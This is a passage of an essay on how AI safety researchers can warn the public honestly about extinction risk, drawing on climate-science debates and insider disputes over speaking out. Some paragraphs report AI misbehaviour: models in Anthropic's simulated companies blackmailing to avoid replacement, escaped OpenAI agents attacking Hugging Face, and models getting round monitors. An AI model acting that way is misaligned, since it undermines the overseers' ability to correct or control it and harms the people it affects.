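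The campaign's effect on CAIS's research is harder to judge. If CAIS now publishes a study showing that Anthropic's models are dangerous, readers have good reason to check it as carefully as they would check a study by Anthropic showing that the models are safe. CAIS can make checking easier by publishing its methods and data and letting Anthropic respond. It could also have kept its research and campaigns in separate organisations, though these would probably have shared some donors and staff.

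Individuals can move between roles more easily than organisations. Dietterich signed the November statement nine months after advising on the International AI Safety Report, and so did Stephen Casper, who had helped to write it. Their signatures don't discredit the report, because many people with other opinions had reviewed their contributions, a safeguard that a report by the two of them alone would have lacked.

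### Which role to take

A researcher choosing between these roles can start with her expertise. Someone who knows one technical subject very well, such as how models evade monitoring, is well suited to be a science arbiter. An honest broker needs to know what each policy would do, so she probably needs colleagues who understand law, economics and diplomacy. A responsible advocate needs to know enough about one policy to defend it against the others.

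She should also work out how confident she is in that policy. Suppose the case for a pause depends on two technical premises that she thinks are each 90% likely to be true, and on two premises about foreign governments and the economy that she thinks are each 60% likely. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 29%. She might still support a pause as the best option available, because a policy can be worth trying even if it will probably fail, but she ought to describe it as a gamble.

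The choice also depends on the researcher's job. Someone working on an official assessment should keep advocacy out of it and be open about that advocacy elsewhere, as Bengio is. An academic with a secure job has the most freedom to choose. Someone who works for a campaign group will look like an advocate whatever she says, so she will usually do better to accept the role than to deny it.

It also helps to look at what other people are already doing. Pielke thinks most heated issues have plenty of advocates, and that brokers add little when rival campaigners have already covered the range of options. By the end of 2026, a pause, a ban on superintelligence and continued competition all had loud defenders, but people patiently comparing them were harder to find. That is a good reason for the next researcher to consider brokering. But if she favours a promising policy that nobody has proposed,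 she has a good reason to consider advocacy instead, because campaigning for it would give politicians an option they didn't have.

A researcher who thinks she has a duty to warn can in principle fulfil it as an honest broker, because warning people doesn't require her to favour a policy. But she does have to volunteer the warning. A science arbiter who thinks everyone may die but waits for a committee to ask the right question hasn't warned anybody, and neither has a pure scientist whose only warning is in the appendix of a technical paper.

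A committee report negotiated by a hundred experts will rarely include one member's fear that the chance of extinction is 25%, and it may describe the disagreement so evenly that readers feel reassured. A member who believes the public is entitled to her own estimate has to give it separately, under her own name. She can do this and still leave the choice of policy to others.

Acting as an honest broker is least adequate for a capabilities researcher whose duty comes from helping to create the danger, because describing the policy options fairly doesn't stop her work from adding to that danger.

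## Wording a warning that is both honest and effective

Whichever role a researcher takes, she usually has to describe the danger in very few words. A television programme may broadcast ten seconds of a long interview, which isn't enough time to give a probability of extinction, a date, her reasons, and the reasons other researchers disagree. Climate scientists faced this problem decades ago, and one of them described it in words that his opponents were still quoting twenty years later.

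### Schneider's double ethical bind

Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist who wanted to keep advocacy out of formal assessments, described the conflict between honesty and effectiveness in an October 1989 interview in Discover magazine. Scientists promise to tell "the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but", which he took to include every doubt and caveat. But he said that scientists are also human beings, and most of them want to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, which takes public support and therefore a lot of media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios," he said, along with simple, dramatic statements that hardly mention any doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" and thought no formula could solve it. Each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, he said, adding, "I hope that means being both."

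His opponents soon shortened the passage. The climate blog ClimateSight prints the original next to the version in a hostile Detroit News editorial, which changed his meaning almost entirely by cutting words. The editorial kept the scary scenarios and the balance between being effective and being honest, but dropped the promise to include every doubt, the aim of reducing climate risk, the words "double ethical bind" and the final sentence.

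In March 1996 Julian Simon, an economist who thought environmentalists were far too gloomy, misquoted Schneider in APS News, the newspaper of the American Physical Society, as saying, "Scientists should consider stretching the truth." Simon told the editor about the mistake once the issue was in print, and the newspaper gave Schneider space to reply. Schneider complained that even the quotation Simon now called correct was out of context, and that he had explained the context to Simon months earlier, when they debated on Australian television. The two were already at odds over a bet. By Schneider's account, he and the biologist Paul Ehrlich had named 15 environmental trends they expected to get worse, and Simon had refused to bet against them.

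Several readers who commented on ClimateSight's post thought the full passage was hardly better than the shortened version, and they had a point. Schneider meant to criticise sound-bite journalism, but "we have to" can easily sound like a recommendation, and someone who talks about balancing honesty against effectiveness seems willing to give up a little honesty. His last sentence rejects that trade-off without explaining how to avoid it.

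Schneider's scientific work is better evidence of what he believed. In 1971 he co-wrote a paper suggesting that pollution might cool the planet more than greenhouse gases warmed it, and a few years later he published what was wrong with it. In the 1980s, early studies suggested that smoke from a nuclear war could cool the land by as much as 35°C. Schneider and his colleagues used better models and reduced the estimate to between 5°C and 15°C in a typical summer case. Santer and Ehrlich (2014) describe both episodes in *Stephen Schneider*. They were his friends, but the papers are public, so readers can check their account. A scientist who approved of exaggeration would have had little reason to publish these corrections.

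Part of the trouble is that Schneider treated honesty as if it meant completeness. Nobody can state every caveat, even in a scientific paper. A more useful test is whether the short version leaves people believing something that the long version would correct. A weather forecaster who leaves out a thermometer's margin of error passes this test, but a researcher who says there is a 10% chance of extinction without mentioning that the figure is her own judgement does not.

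A researcher can use this test to rule out short statements that would mislead people, then choose the most effective of the rest. Sometimes none is left, and she may have to ask for more time or decline the interview.

### Schneider's way out

Schneider complained that people who quoted the passage also left out his solutions. He wanted scientists to separate "what can happen" and "what are the odds", which he considered scientific questions, from "what to do", which depends on values. Listeners need answers to the first two together. "AI could kill everyone" omits the odds, and "the risk is only 1%" doesn't specify whether the risk is of losing a job or of the end of humanity.

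He also wanted scientists to say whether a probability was objective or subjective, and what it was based on. Every probability given for extinction from AI is subjective, and a researcher can make that clear by calling it "my estimate".

For short statements he recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. His favourite compared the climate to a pair of dice. Greenhouse gases load the dice, so hot summers come up more often, but no single hot summer proves that the dice are loaded. The metaphor suits AI less well because humanity can go extinct only once, so there is no series of rolls to watch.

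Coxon's phrase "gambling with our lives" meets most of Schneider's request, since a gambler may win. An essay in Asterisk praises the title of the economist William Nordhaus's *The Climate Casino* for a similar reason, and argues that we don't need to know exactly how dangerous three or four degrees of warming would be before acting to prevent it. Admitting doubt need not weaken a researcher's warning. The sentence "Nobody knows whether we could control such a system" is frightening because of the doubt it admits.

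Another of Coxon's comparisons works less well. In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, he said that the development of AI doesn't look very different from *The Terminator*. The comparison conveys urgency but no uncertainty, and it lets sceptics reply that he is describing a film.

Schneider's other remedy was to write at several lengths. He told Mongabay (2009) that scientists need a sound bite and an opinion piece, backed by websites, articles and books that give the full story. Anyone who doubts the short version can then look up the caveats.

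He followed his own advice about values in a television discussion shortly before he died in 2010. He said that he would not take a 10% risk with the planet's life-support system, and immediately added that this was a personal view based on his values. He also complained that reporters like to set "end of the world" against "good for you", the two outcomes he thought least likely. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% can expect the same treatment. She thinks humanity will probably survive, but a producer who needs someone to argue with an optimist will introduce her as someone who predicts extinction.

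### Objections from Curry and Russill

Judith Curry, who had rejected Michael Mann's call for more activism by scientists, thinks advocates largely create Schneider's problem themselves. According to Curry, in *Stephen Schneider and the ‘Double Ethical Bind’ of Climate Change*, the bind arises when a scientist tries to influence the public and policy, but not when she talks to reporters about her latest research.

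She is right that the pressure to exaggerate grows as a scientist moves along Donner's continuum towards policy. A researcher explaining the results of one experiment has little need to frighten anyone. But a warning does no good unless people listen, so if a researcher has a duty to warn, she faces the bind even if she never mentions a law. A researcher who isn't seeking influence may face it too, because a reporter who calls about an experiment may well end up asking whether AI will kill us.

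Curry also suspects that scientists use metaphors to win political support rather than to help people understand, and she points out that they can avoid the mainstream media by writing blogs. Coxon did something like this in seven posts that no editor shortened. Much of the coverage still reduced them to one sentence, because readers and reporters cut things too. Curry agrees completely with two of Schneider's remedies, publishing at several levels of detail and explaining how scientists reach their conclusions.

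The communication scholar Chris Russill, whose paper Curry quotes at length, admired Schneider but thought that advising scientists on how to succeed in the media as they are may entrench practices that ought to be challenged. One of Schneider's rules is to talk to reporters often or not at all, since people get better with practice. That rule is hard on a researcher who gives her first interviews the day after she resigns. Russill concluded that Schneider had found a way to cope with difficult circumstances but had not rethought how scientists should communicate when a danger is urgent and uncertain.

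This criticism matters little to someone who has an interview tomorrow and needs a way of coping. Russill raised a more serious worry, that Schneider's treatment of uncertainty might extend scientists' authority into questions that ordinary people should judge. When Hubinger says 10%, the argument easily turns to whether the right number is 10% or 1%, and few people feel able to join it. But everyone can have an opinion on whether a company may impose even a 1% risk of death on the whole world, and a researcher who gives a number can raise that question too.

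### Saying too little

People usually look for exaggeration in a warning, but a researcher can also mislead them by making a danger sound smaller than she thinks it is.

The NASA climate scientist James Hansen gave evidence in a lawsuit that car manufacturers had brought against California's air regulator. He believed that sea level would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. The manufacturers' lawyer challenged him to "name one" glaciologist who agreed publicly. Hansen couldn't do it on the spot, although scientists who studied the ice had seemed deeply worried in private conversations and correspondence. *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (Hansen, 2007) attributes their public silence to a habit of caution that Hansen called scientific reticence.

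Hansen thought that scientists learned to be reticent partly from what happened to their colleagues. In 1978 John Mercer warned that burning fossil fuels could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise the sea by several metres. Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative. After Hansen published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his research. At a conference later that decade, participants told a reporter that most of them would say in a secret ballot that greenhouse warming had probably begun. They were bothered that Hansen had told Congress things they were "reluctant to say" themselves.

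Hansen's best example is the 2007 projection by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres this century. The range left out rapid changes in ice sheet flow because the IPCC didn't know how to estimate them, and it said so. Many people still took the range as a forecast of the actual rise, and news reports announced that scientists had lowered their predictions. Even if every sentence in the IPCC's account was accurate, readers could come away with a belief that the IPCC would have corrected.

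Hansen's account is weak evidence of a general habit of reticence. He relied mostly on his own experience and admitted that he couldn't see how to prove that reticence existed. Some of his colleagues may just have disagreed with him. To show how fast the sea might rise, he supposed that the ice sheets would add one centimetre to sea level between 2005 and 2015 and that this amount would double every decade, which gives about five metres by the end of the century. He conceded that he couldn't prove the doubling time, so a glaciologist who declined to repeat the five-metre figure in public wasn't necessarily hiding anything.

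Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues gave more systematic evidence in *Climate change prediction* (2013), which compared past forecasts with what happened. In 2001 the IPCC had projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year on average, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006. Arctic sea ice also melted faster in summer than the models had suggested, while temperatures rose roughly as expected. Brysse and colleagues called the pattern "erring on the side of least drama". They think scientists value restraint so highly that they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. In one of their interviews, Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that many scientists' own best guesses about future climate were worse than those in the IPCC's reports.

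Scientists also remember the criticism that follows when a dramatic forecast fails. In February 1992, NASA warned that a large ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The chemistry was sound, but the rest of the winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. Although NASA had said only that a hole *could* open, the Washington Times accused it of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman promised no more press releases "until we have a complete story to tell". In 2011, after an unusually long cold spell, an Arctic hole comparable to some Antarctic holes did form.

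Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that they looked at a small share of all climate projections and that some of the reviews they relied on used much of the same data. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, erred in the other direction and overestimated both warming and sea-level rise. The stronger claim that climate scientists badly underestimated climate change is probably wrong. When a New York Times opinion piece made it, a climate researcher who reviewed the piece for the fact-checking site Science Feedback found numerous errors and replied that projections had been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s. It seems fair to conclude that large committees sometimes lean towards the less dramatic answer, but that doesn't justify doubling an expert's estimate.

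#### Softened phrasing and vivid experiments in AI

Coxon's remark that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" is a charge of the same kind. People can compare what AI staff say in public with what they say in private, but they can't test the charge against later events, the way Brysse and colleagues tested the IPCC. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) describes dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI, whom its reporters talked to over several months, as sounding "increasingly spooked".

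The companies have a commercial interest in overstating how powerful their products will be and in understating how likely those products are to kill people, so an executive could easily do both in the same interview.

A calm warning can still be honest. An executive who calmly says there is a one-in-five chance of extinction has hidden nothing. If he believes the chance is that high but says only that AI carries risks his company takes seriously, he misleads most listeners, who will imagine something much smaller. Giving a number helps because a calm tone does little to make it seem smaller.

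Some AI researchers have deliberately sought dramatic results. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the company's "blackmail exercise" was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". Anthropic placed 16 models in simulated companies and gave them conflicting goals or threatened to replace them. Under some conditions, models resorted to blackmail. *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (Davila Montenegro, 2026) points out that the scenarios deliberately restricted the harmless alternatives.

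The blackmail experiment is probably the closest thing in AI to Schneider's scary scenarios. Researchers can reasonably choose a vivid experiment, and this one revealed a real failure. But a researcher who tells a minister that AI models blackmail people to avoid being replaced should add that this happened in a simulation that left the models few other options. Otherwise, the minister may think it is happening in real offices.

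### What Coxon's critics wanted

Several journalists complained that Coxon had frightened people without telling them enough. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, called Coxon's post vague. Coxon had named no project to shut down and no leader who should resign, and he had published no emails or screenshots. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted that this would lead to "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle on either company, because he had revealed nothing private about their practices.

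Krietzberg's description is accurate, but it is a criticism only if Coxon was trying to expose wrongdoing. He was mostly reporting his colleagues' beliefs, which Hubinger and Marks soon confirmed.

The demand for proof is more reasonable for Coxon's claim that neither company is acting responsibly, because that is an accusation and readers can fairly ask what the companies did. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, so his case against it has to be that joining the race is irresponsible in itself. It would have been fairer to say so in the thread.

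The complaint that Coxon offered no remedy is about effectiveness, not honesty, since a warning can be complete without a policy. He did mention a temporary ban but didn't explain how it would work. His most direct request was for other researchers to rethink their work, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported. Researchers could act on that right away, but everyone else had to work out for themselves what to do.

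Frightening people is a fault only if they end up more frightened than the evidence justifies. Forlini describes a friend, an arts reporter, who asked her what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse". Coxon had written "could", which is weaker than "impending". This is only one person's question, but it shows how easily people turn a possibility into a prediction when nobody gives them a probability.

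Some of the better complaints were about accuracy. Coxon wrote that no other human activity poses this level of danger. Gizmodo's *The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All* cited in response a war involving the country with the largest nuclear arsenal and continuing greenhouse gas emissions. Coxon may be right, but he gave no evidence for the comparison, and the warning would have lost very little without that comparison.

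People also remember forecasts that fail. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months from runaway self-improvement. Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s and 1980s, whatever emergency programmes anyone began. One reader told ClimateSight that he had dropped out of school and thought about emigrating because of Ehrlich's claims, and had been wary of scientists' environmental warnings ever since. Ehrlich would have been much less wrong if he had said there was a 20% chance of such a famine.

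#### In defence of a general warning

There are still good reasons to give a warning without documents. The most specific evidence may be confidential, or too dangerous to publish. If the danger comes from the direction of a whole industry, a scandal at one company might even mislead people, because they could relax once the company fixed that problem. Forlini herself suggests that Coxon's lack of detail may make it easier for other researchers to speak, since they won't feel they have to prove a case first.

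The general version of the warning also spread quickly. According to Fortune (2026), Senator Sanders repeated within a day its central point that the people building the technology admit it could threaten humanity's future. Constantin describes scientists, the Pentagon and Washington as split over the warning. Axios called such warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but still thought members of Congress needed to hear them.

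This defence covers the missing emails and screenshots, but not the missing probability or reasons, which don't have to be secret. Coxon could have given his own estimate and supported it with public evidence, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents. Forlini thinks that incident helped his post spread because it gave people a tangible example of AI going wrong. A researcher can use an incident in this way, but Russill noticed a problem with relying on them. If she suggests that disasters are what should persuade people, they may reasonably decide to wait for the next one, even though it could be the catastrophe she is warning about.

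### Rewriting one sentence

Many people encountered Coxon's claim as "AI could kill us all by the end of the decade." Coxon had said that the people building AI believe this, so the short version turns a report of their belief into a forecast. A researcher who wants to make that forecast herself has to decide what she means by it.

Suppose that in September 2026 a safety researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, with the risk spread evenly over that time. The end of 2030 is about 4.3 years away, so her estimate for that date is 1 − 0.9^0.43, or about 4%. If she expects the danger to arrive only with self-improving systems, and doubts that these will exist before 2029, her estimate should be lower still. Davila Montenegro makes the related point that predicting AI will have dangerous abilities by 2030 is much easier than predicting that companies will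 also deploy it, that it will defeat the safeguards, and that it will finish killing everyone by then.

With these invented figures, she might say:

> I think there's about a 4% chance that AI systems we can't control will have killed everyone, or nearly everyone, by the end of 2030, and about a 10% chance by September 2036. Nobody can measure this, so these figures are my own judgement, based on how much AI is speeding up AI research, on tests in which models got round their monitors, and on the lack of any proven way to control a system far more capable than we are. Other researchers know most of the same evidence and think the chance is close to zero, often because they doubt that such systems are near. I think 4% is far too high a risk to take with everyone's life, but that's a moral opinion, and yours counts as much as mine. I'd like governments to agree to slow down together until we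 know how to control these systems, though I'm less sure that would work than that the danger is real.

This statement takes a little over a minute to read aloud. It contains an event, a probability, a date, a basis, some dissent, a value judgement and a remedy, roughly in order of importance to the listener. A researcher who wants to warn people but not campaign can leave out the last sentence without weakening the warning.

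The figure of 4% still looks more precise than it is. She could more honestly give a range, such as 1% to 10%, but a headline writer would probably pick the higher number. Davila Montenegro would also want her to say which observations would change her estimate. There is no room for that here, so it belongs in the long version, along with a statement of her financial interests.

#### Cutting it to ten seconds

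If the programme wants one sentence, she could offer this:

> My guess is that there's a 4% chance AI kills nearly everyone by the end of 2030, though many experts think that's far too high.

| Element | What the sentence keeps | What the listener loses |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI kills nearly everyone | How it would happen, which could as easily be a terrorist using AI as a loss of control |
| Probability | 4% | Very little |
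| Date | The end of 2030 | The higher risk by 2036, so the danger may seem to end in 2030 |
| Basis | "My own guess" | Every reason for the guess |
| Dissent | Many experts disagree | Why they disagree |
| Value judgement | Nothing | The speaker's opinion, which listeners can replace with their own |
| Remedy | Nothing | Any idea of what to do |

The sentence is incomplete as a warning, mainly because it leaves out the researcher's reasons. Without them, a listener can't judge between her and the experts who disagree with her, and has to go by who seems more trustworthy.

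She could make room for a reason by leaving out that other experts disagree: "My own guess is that there's a 4% chance AI kills nearly everyone by the end of 2030, because nobody knows how to control what we're building." That version is more persuasive but also more misleading, since many listeners will assume that her colleagues agree with her. This is Schneider's bind again, and she should keep the disagreement and give the reason somewhere else.

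Even so, the revised sentence is far better than her original, "AI could kill us all by the end of the decade," which would be just as true if the chance were one in a million. The revision is about fifteen words longer, but listeners learn from it roughly how worried she is, by what date she thinks the catastrophe could happen, and that other experts disagree.

She also has to expect other people to cut it further. The Detroit News could easily change Schneider's meaning because he put his doubts in separate sentences, and an editor can remove a whole sentence without readers noticing. Her version puts the probability in the same clause as the deaths, which makes it harder to remove. The dissent comes at the end, where it is easiest to drop. If that worries her, she can begin with it: "Many experts disagree with me, but I think there's a 4% chance that AI kills nearly everyone by the end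 of 2030."

A researcher should publish the long version of her warning before she gives an interview, and link to it wherever she posts the short one. When ClimateSight's author searched for the shortened Schneider quote, she found thousands of copies. Suspecting that something was missing, she wrote to Schneider, who called it "a major misquote" and directed her to the explanation on his website. Few readers will go to that much trouble, but a good reporter will follow a link.

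## Speaking from inside an AI company, or leaving it

Unlike an academic, who can publish the long version of her warning whenever she likes, a researcher at a frontier company may need permission first and could lose money or influence by publishing without it. She can also leave the company, an option that matters less to the academic.

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote the standard account of this choice, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Someone who thinks an organisation is getting worse can leave it, which he called exit, or complain to its managers or anyone else who will listen, which he called voice. Loyalty delays exit, which gives voice more time to work. Managers also listen more to people who might leave. But if leaving is too easy, the people who care most leave first, and managers no longer hear their complaints. One of Hirschman's examples was Nigeria's railways, which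 stayed bad despite competition from lorries because the customers who would have complained most had already switched.

A researcher who quits an AI company still has to live with whatever the company builds, unlike someone who can escape a brand of soap they dislike by buying another. Hirschman thought that in cases like this, exit meant resigning in protest and fighting the organisation from outside.

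Hirschman also noticed that an official who stays to prevent something worse can become trapped. Her reason for staying gets stronger as the organisation deteriorates, so she may never leave. He had in mind American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War. Their colleagues tolerated them as the resident doubters, and soon learned to predict and discount their objections. A safety researcher can protect herself a little by writing down what her company would have to do for her to leave, and giving a copy to a friend who works elsewhere.

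### What staff have agreed to

Staff at frontier companies normally sign confidentiality agreements covering information such as unpublished results and training methods. These agreements still apply after they leave. An opinion based on public evidence isn't a company secret, so the agreements don't usually stop a researcher from saying that AI could kill everyone, but they may stop her from giving her best reasons if they depend on confidential information.

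Companies also control who talks to the press. In a debate on the online forum LessWrong in September 2025, Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, described how he thinks this works at large companies. Managers let employees give interviews if they trust them not to cause bad headlines, and press officers often insist on the right to edit a podcast. An employee who said something inflammatory would probably keep her job but lose permission to give interviews. If she kept giving them, the company might sack her. Nanda thought a post on a personal account was much less serious.

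Money can be a stronger restraint. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. The news site Vox reported the terms in May 2024, and OpenAI soon told former staff they could keep their equity. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses, and told the people who had signed them that they were free to raise safety concerns.

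Secret agreements of this kind deprive the public of criticism, and may also lead people to take the silence of former staff as a sign that all is well.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to drop agreements that bar criticism of the company over risks, to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent body, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name, and the four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

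Their last request is the hardest to grant because the employee herself would decide when the other channels had failed. If she misjudged that, she might release something dangerous that nobody could take back.

### Writing an internal memo

An internal memo can include confidential evidence that a public warning has to leave out, and some of its readers can change next month's training run. Nanda recommended that anyone who wants to change a company's culture circulate a memo widely and post the most convincing examples of alarming AI behaviour in popular internal channels. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Nanda's main opponent in the debate, agreed that a little-known researcher would probably achieve more this way than by speaking publicly.

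An internal memo most often fails by changing nothing. Managers can praise its candour and carry on as before, and its writer becomes known as a doubter. She has a better chance if she asks a named person to make a specific decision by a set date, such as to delay a training run until the company can detect a certain kind of deception. If the date passes without a decision, she at least knows that the memo has failed.

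Raising concerns inside a company can also be risky. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, said that he received a formal warning after sharing a memo about the company's weak security with board members. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, and denied that his concerns were the reason. In January 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and said her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal. Outsiders and most colleagues can't tell who is right in either case, so colleagues may decide to keep their own concerns to themselves.

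### Speaking in a personal capacity

Samuel Marks wrote in September 2026 that he was speaking for himself and not for Anthropic. Staff use this disclaimer to separate their opinions from their employer's, but journalists usually mention the employer anyway because the affiliation makes the opinion newsworthy.

The LessWrong debate was about whether safety researchers ought to make such statements. Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau, who posts as Ishual, began it with an essay about people who work at AI companies, think the race between the companies is unacceptably dangerous and would prefer a ban. They argued that these people should say so publicly, even if they keep their jobs. They also argued that others worried about AI should praise those who speak out and be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who join a company and stay silent.

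#### Would common knowledge be enough?

Bagiński and Buteau's main argument was about coordination. They compared AI companies to hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Each hunter would prefer to share a stag, but will go after one only if they expect the others to come too.

Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both slow down. A company that races gains 1 whatever the other does, and one that slows down alone gains nothing. If a company thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, it expects to gain 3*p* from slowing down and 1 from racing, so it should slow down if *p* is more than a third. Public statements by the rival's staff could raise *p* above that level without anyone changing what they want.

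The argument is weaker if a company would rather win the race than see everyone slow down. If it gains 5 by racing while its rival slows down, and the other figures stay the same, it does better by racing, whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a comparison Axios makes in the headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Companies in that position need a way to check on each other and punish cheating, and sincere statements can't replace it.

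Real companies probably differ in which game they are playing. Leaders who expect the winner to die along with everyone else are in a stag hunt, while those who expect the winner to get rich are in a prisoner's dilemma. Warnings may therefore help by changing what executives expect from winning, as well as what they expect their rivals to do.

#### Nanda's case for protecting influence

Nanda disagreed that a ban is the best policy to push for. He thought a ban had almost no chance politically and that governments would probably implement it badly. If he campaigned for a policy, he would choose one more likely to be adopted.

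Nanda also doubted that many people would notice. Geoffrey Hinton had already warned the public, so warnings from a few more safety researchers would add little. Even if half of the companies' safety staff called for a shutdown, the other half would disagree, and politicians would still see a divided field. If people did notice, senior managers might see safety researchers as troublemakers. Nanda wanted to keep his influence with those managers because he hoped to persuade them to use safer methods and make good decisions in a crisis.

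He argued that someone who thinks a ban matters most has little reason to work at an AI company, while someone who prefers gradual improvements shouldn't risk her influence there by calling for a ban.

#### Soares's case for candour

Soares replied that people outside the companies, especially policymakers, don't know whether the danger is real and look to the companies' researchers for a sign. If these researchers act as though their work is ordinary, he argued, policymakers will reasonably conclude that it is. He said several elected officials had responded to the companies' warnings by pointing out that the companies hadn't asked anyone to stop them.

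He didn't think his argument depended on a ban being feasible. A researcher who says she would prefer everyone to stop, including her own employer, tells officials how serious she thinks the danger is. They may then respond more sensibly, in ways nobody can plan.

Soares had made a broader version of this argument in a June 2025 essay, "A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger". He wrote that listeners notice how a speaker feels about her own opinion, so they will treat extinction as an embarrassing subject if she does, and are more likely to take it seriously if she presents it as an obvious and serious problem. Part of his evidence was the response he and Eliezer Yudkowsky got when they sought endorsements for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That is rather weak evidence, since people who found the book absurd had no reason to endorse it. But the advice is easy to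 follow and doesn't require anyone to exaggerate.

The two came closest to a direct clash over interviews. Soares asked only that a researcher on a podcast about alignment mention, in a friendly tone, that the whole situation is crazy and that it would be better to stop, then return to her subject. Nanda replied that the researcher might well lose permission to give interviews if she did this.

Soares thought that a company with such a rule was using its safety researchers to reassure the public. He said that a researcher who gets a warning should first argue with the company, because the warning might just be bureaucratic habit. If the company insisted, he thought she would probably do more good elsewhere and should say publicly why she had left. Nanda thought Soares was reading far too much into an ordinary media policy. He said that press officers try to protect a company's image, and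 that a researcher who wants safer training methods deals with different people.

Nanda is probably right that a researcher can learn little about the rest of a company from its press office's caution. But Soares has the stronger argument about interviews. Nanda admitted that someone who watched his recent podcast appearance and assumed he was speaking his mind fully might draw some wrong conclusions. He thought this drawback was real but acceptable, and that audiences should expect corporate speakers to hold back. Many listeners, however, won't expect this of a scientist who sounds frank.

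The more public a researcher's job is, the stronger her reason to be candid about how likely she thinks catastrophe is. If she regularly explains her safety work to large audiences, she can easily mislead them by leaving out that she expects it to fail, whereas a researcher who never speaks in public misleads hardly anyone by staying silent about extinction.

#### What other staff wrote

Several company employees joined the debate and disagreed with each other. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe "seems really bad", and that he wished the companies could coordinate not to. Nanda pointed out that even someone who opposed any government ban could agree with Gao's statement.

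An Anthropic employee who worked on capabilities went much further, calling the world's approach to AI incredibly reckless. He was about 70% confident that a decades-long global moratorium would be better than the status quo. He still thought his job was probably good on balance, because he wanted Anthropic in particular to have influence. He often said such things at work and didn't feel he suffered for it. His example undermines Nanda's dilemma, since he openly favored a moratorium while working at an AI company.

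One OpenAI employee defended Gao's right to speak but opposed a ban or a pause. A second thought the chance of superintelligence killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades was tiny, and felt good about speeding up OpenAI's work. He thought a pause would deprive people of AI's benefits and let computing power accumulate, causing a sudden jump in progress once the pause ended. He would support agreeing in advance to ban dangerous superintelligence.

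A participant had signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause but now thought it was premature. Early demands can use up political support, and a later pause might achieve more because AI systems could do much of the safety research.

These disagreements support Nanda's prediction that more openness would reveal a divided field. The public has as much right to know about the disagreement as about researchers' fear of catastrophe, so it isn't a reason for them to stay silent.

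Others objected to the social pressure that Bagiński and Buteau recommended. If safety researchers earn praise for sounding alarmed and suspicion for staying quiet, some will sound more alarmed than they are, and their statements will become worse evidence. This is a good reason to judge colleagues by whether they are candid, even when they say they aren't worried.

A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind described a less visible deterrent, a "vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, though looking back he could often find nothing concrete to be afraid of. He suggested looking for statements so reasonable that a company would plainly be wrong to fire someone for making them.

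### Signing a joint letter

A joint letter spreads the risk among its signatories and shows outsiders how many people agree. On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier companies published one called "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger thezvi reprinted in full the next day in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter begins with AI's possible benefits. The signatories then say that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk of AI advancing beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical and political tools the world would need "to deliberately pace the frontier".

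The signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network says in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that those he had spoken to didn't want a pause, but wanted to be able to have one later, with someone other than the companies checking that everyone was complying.

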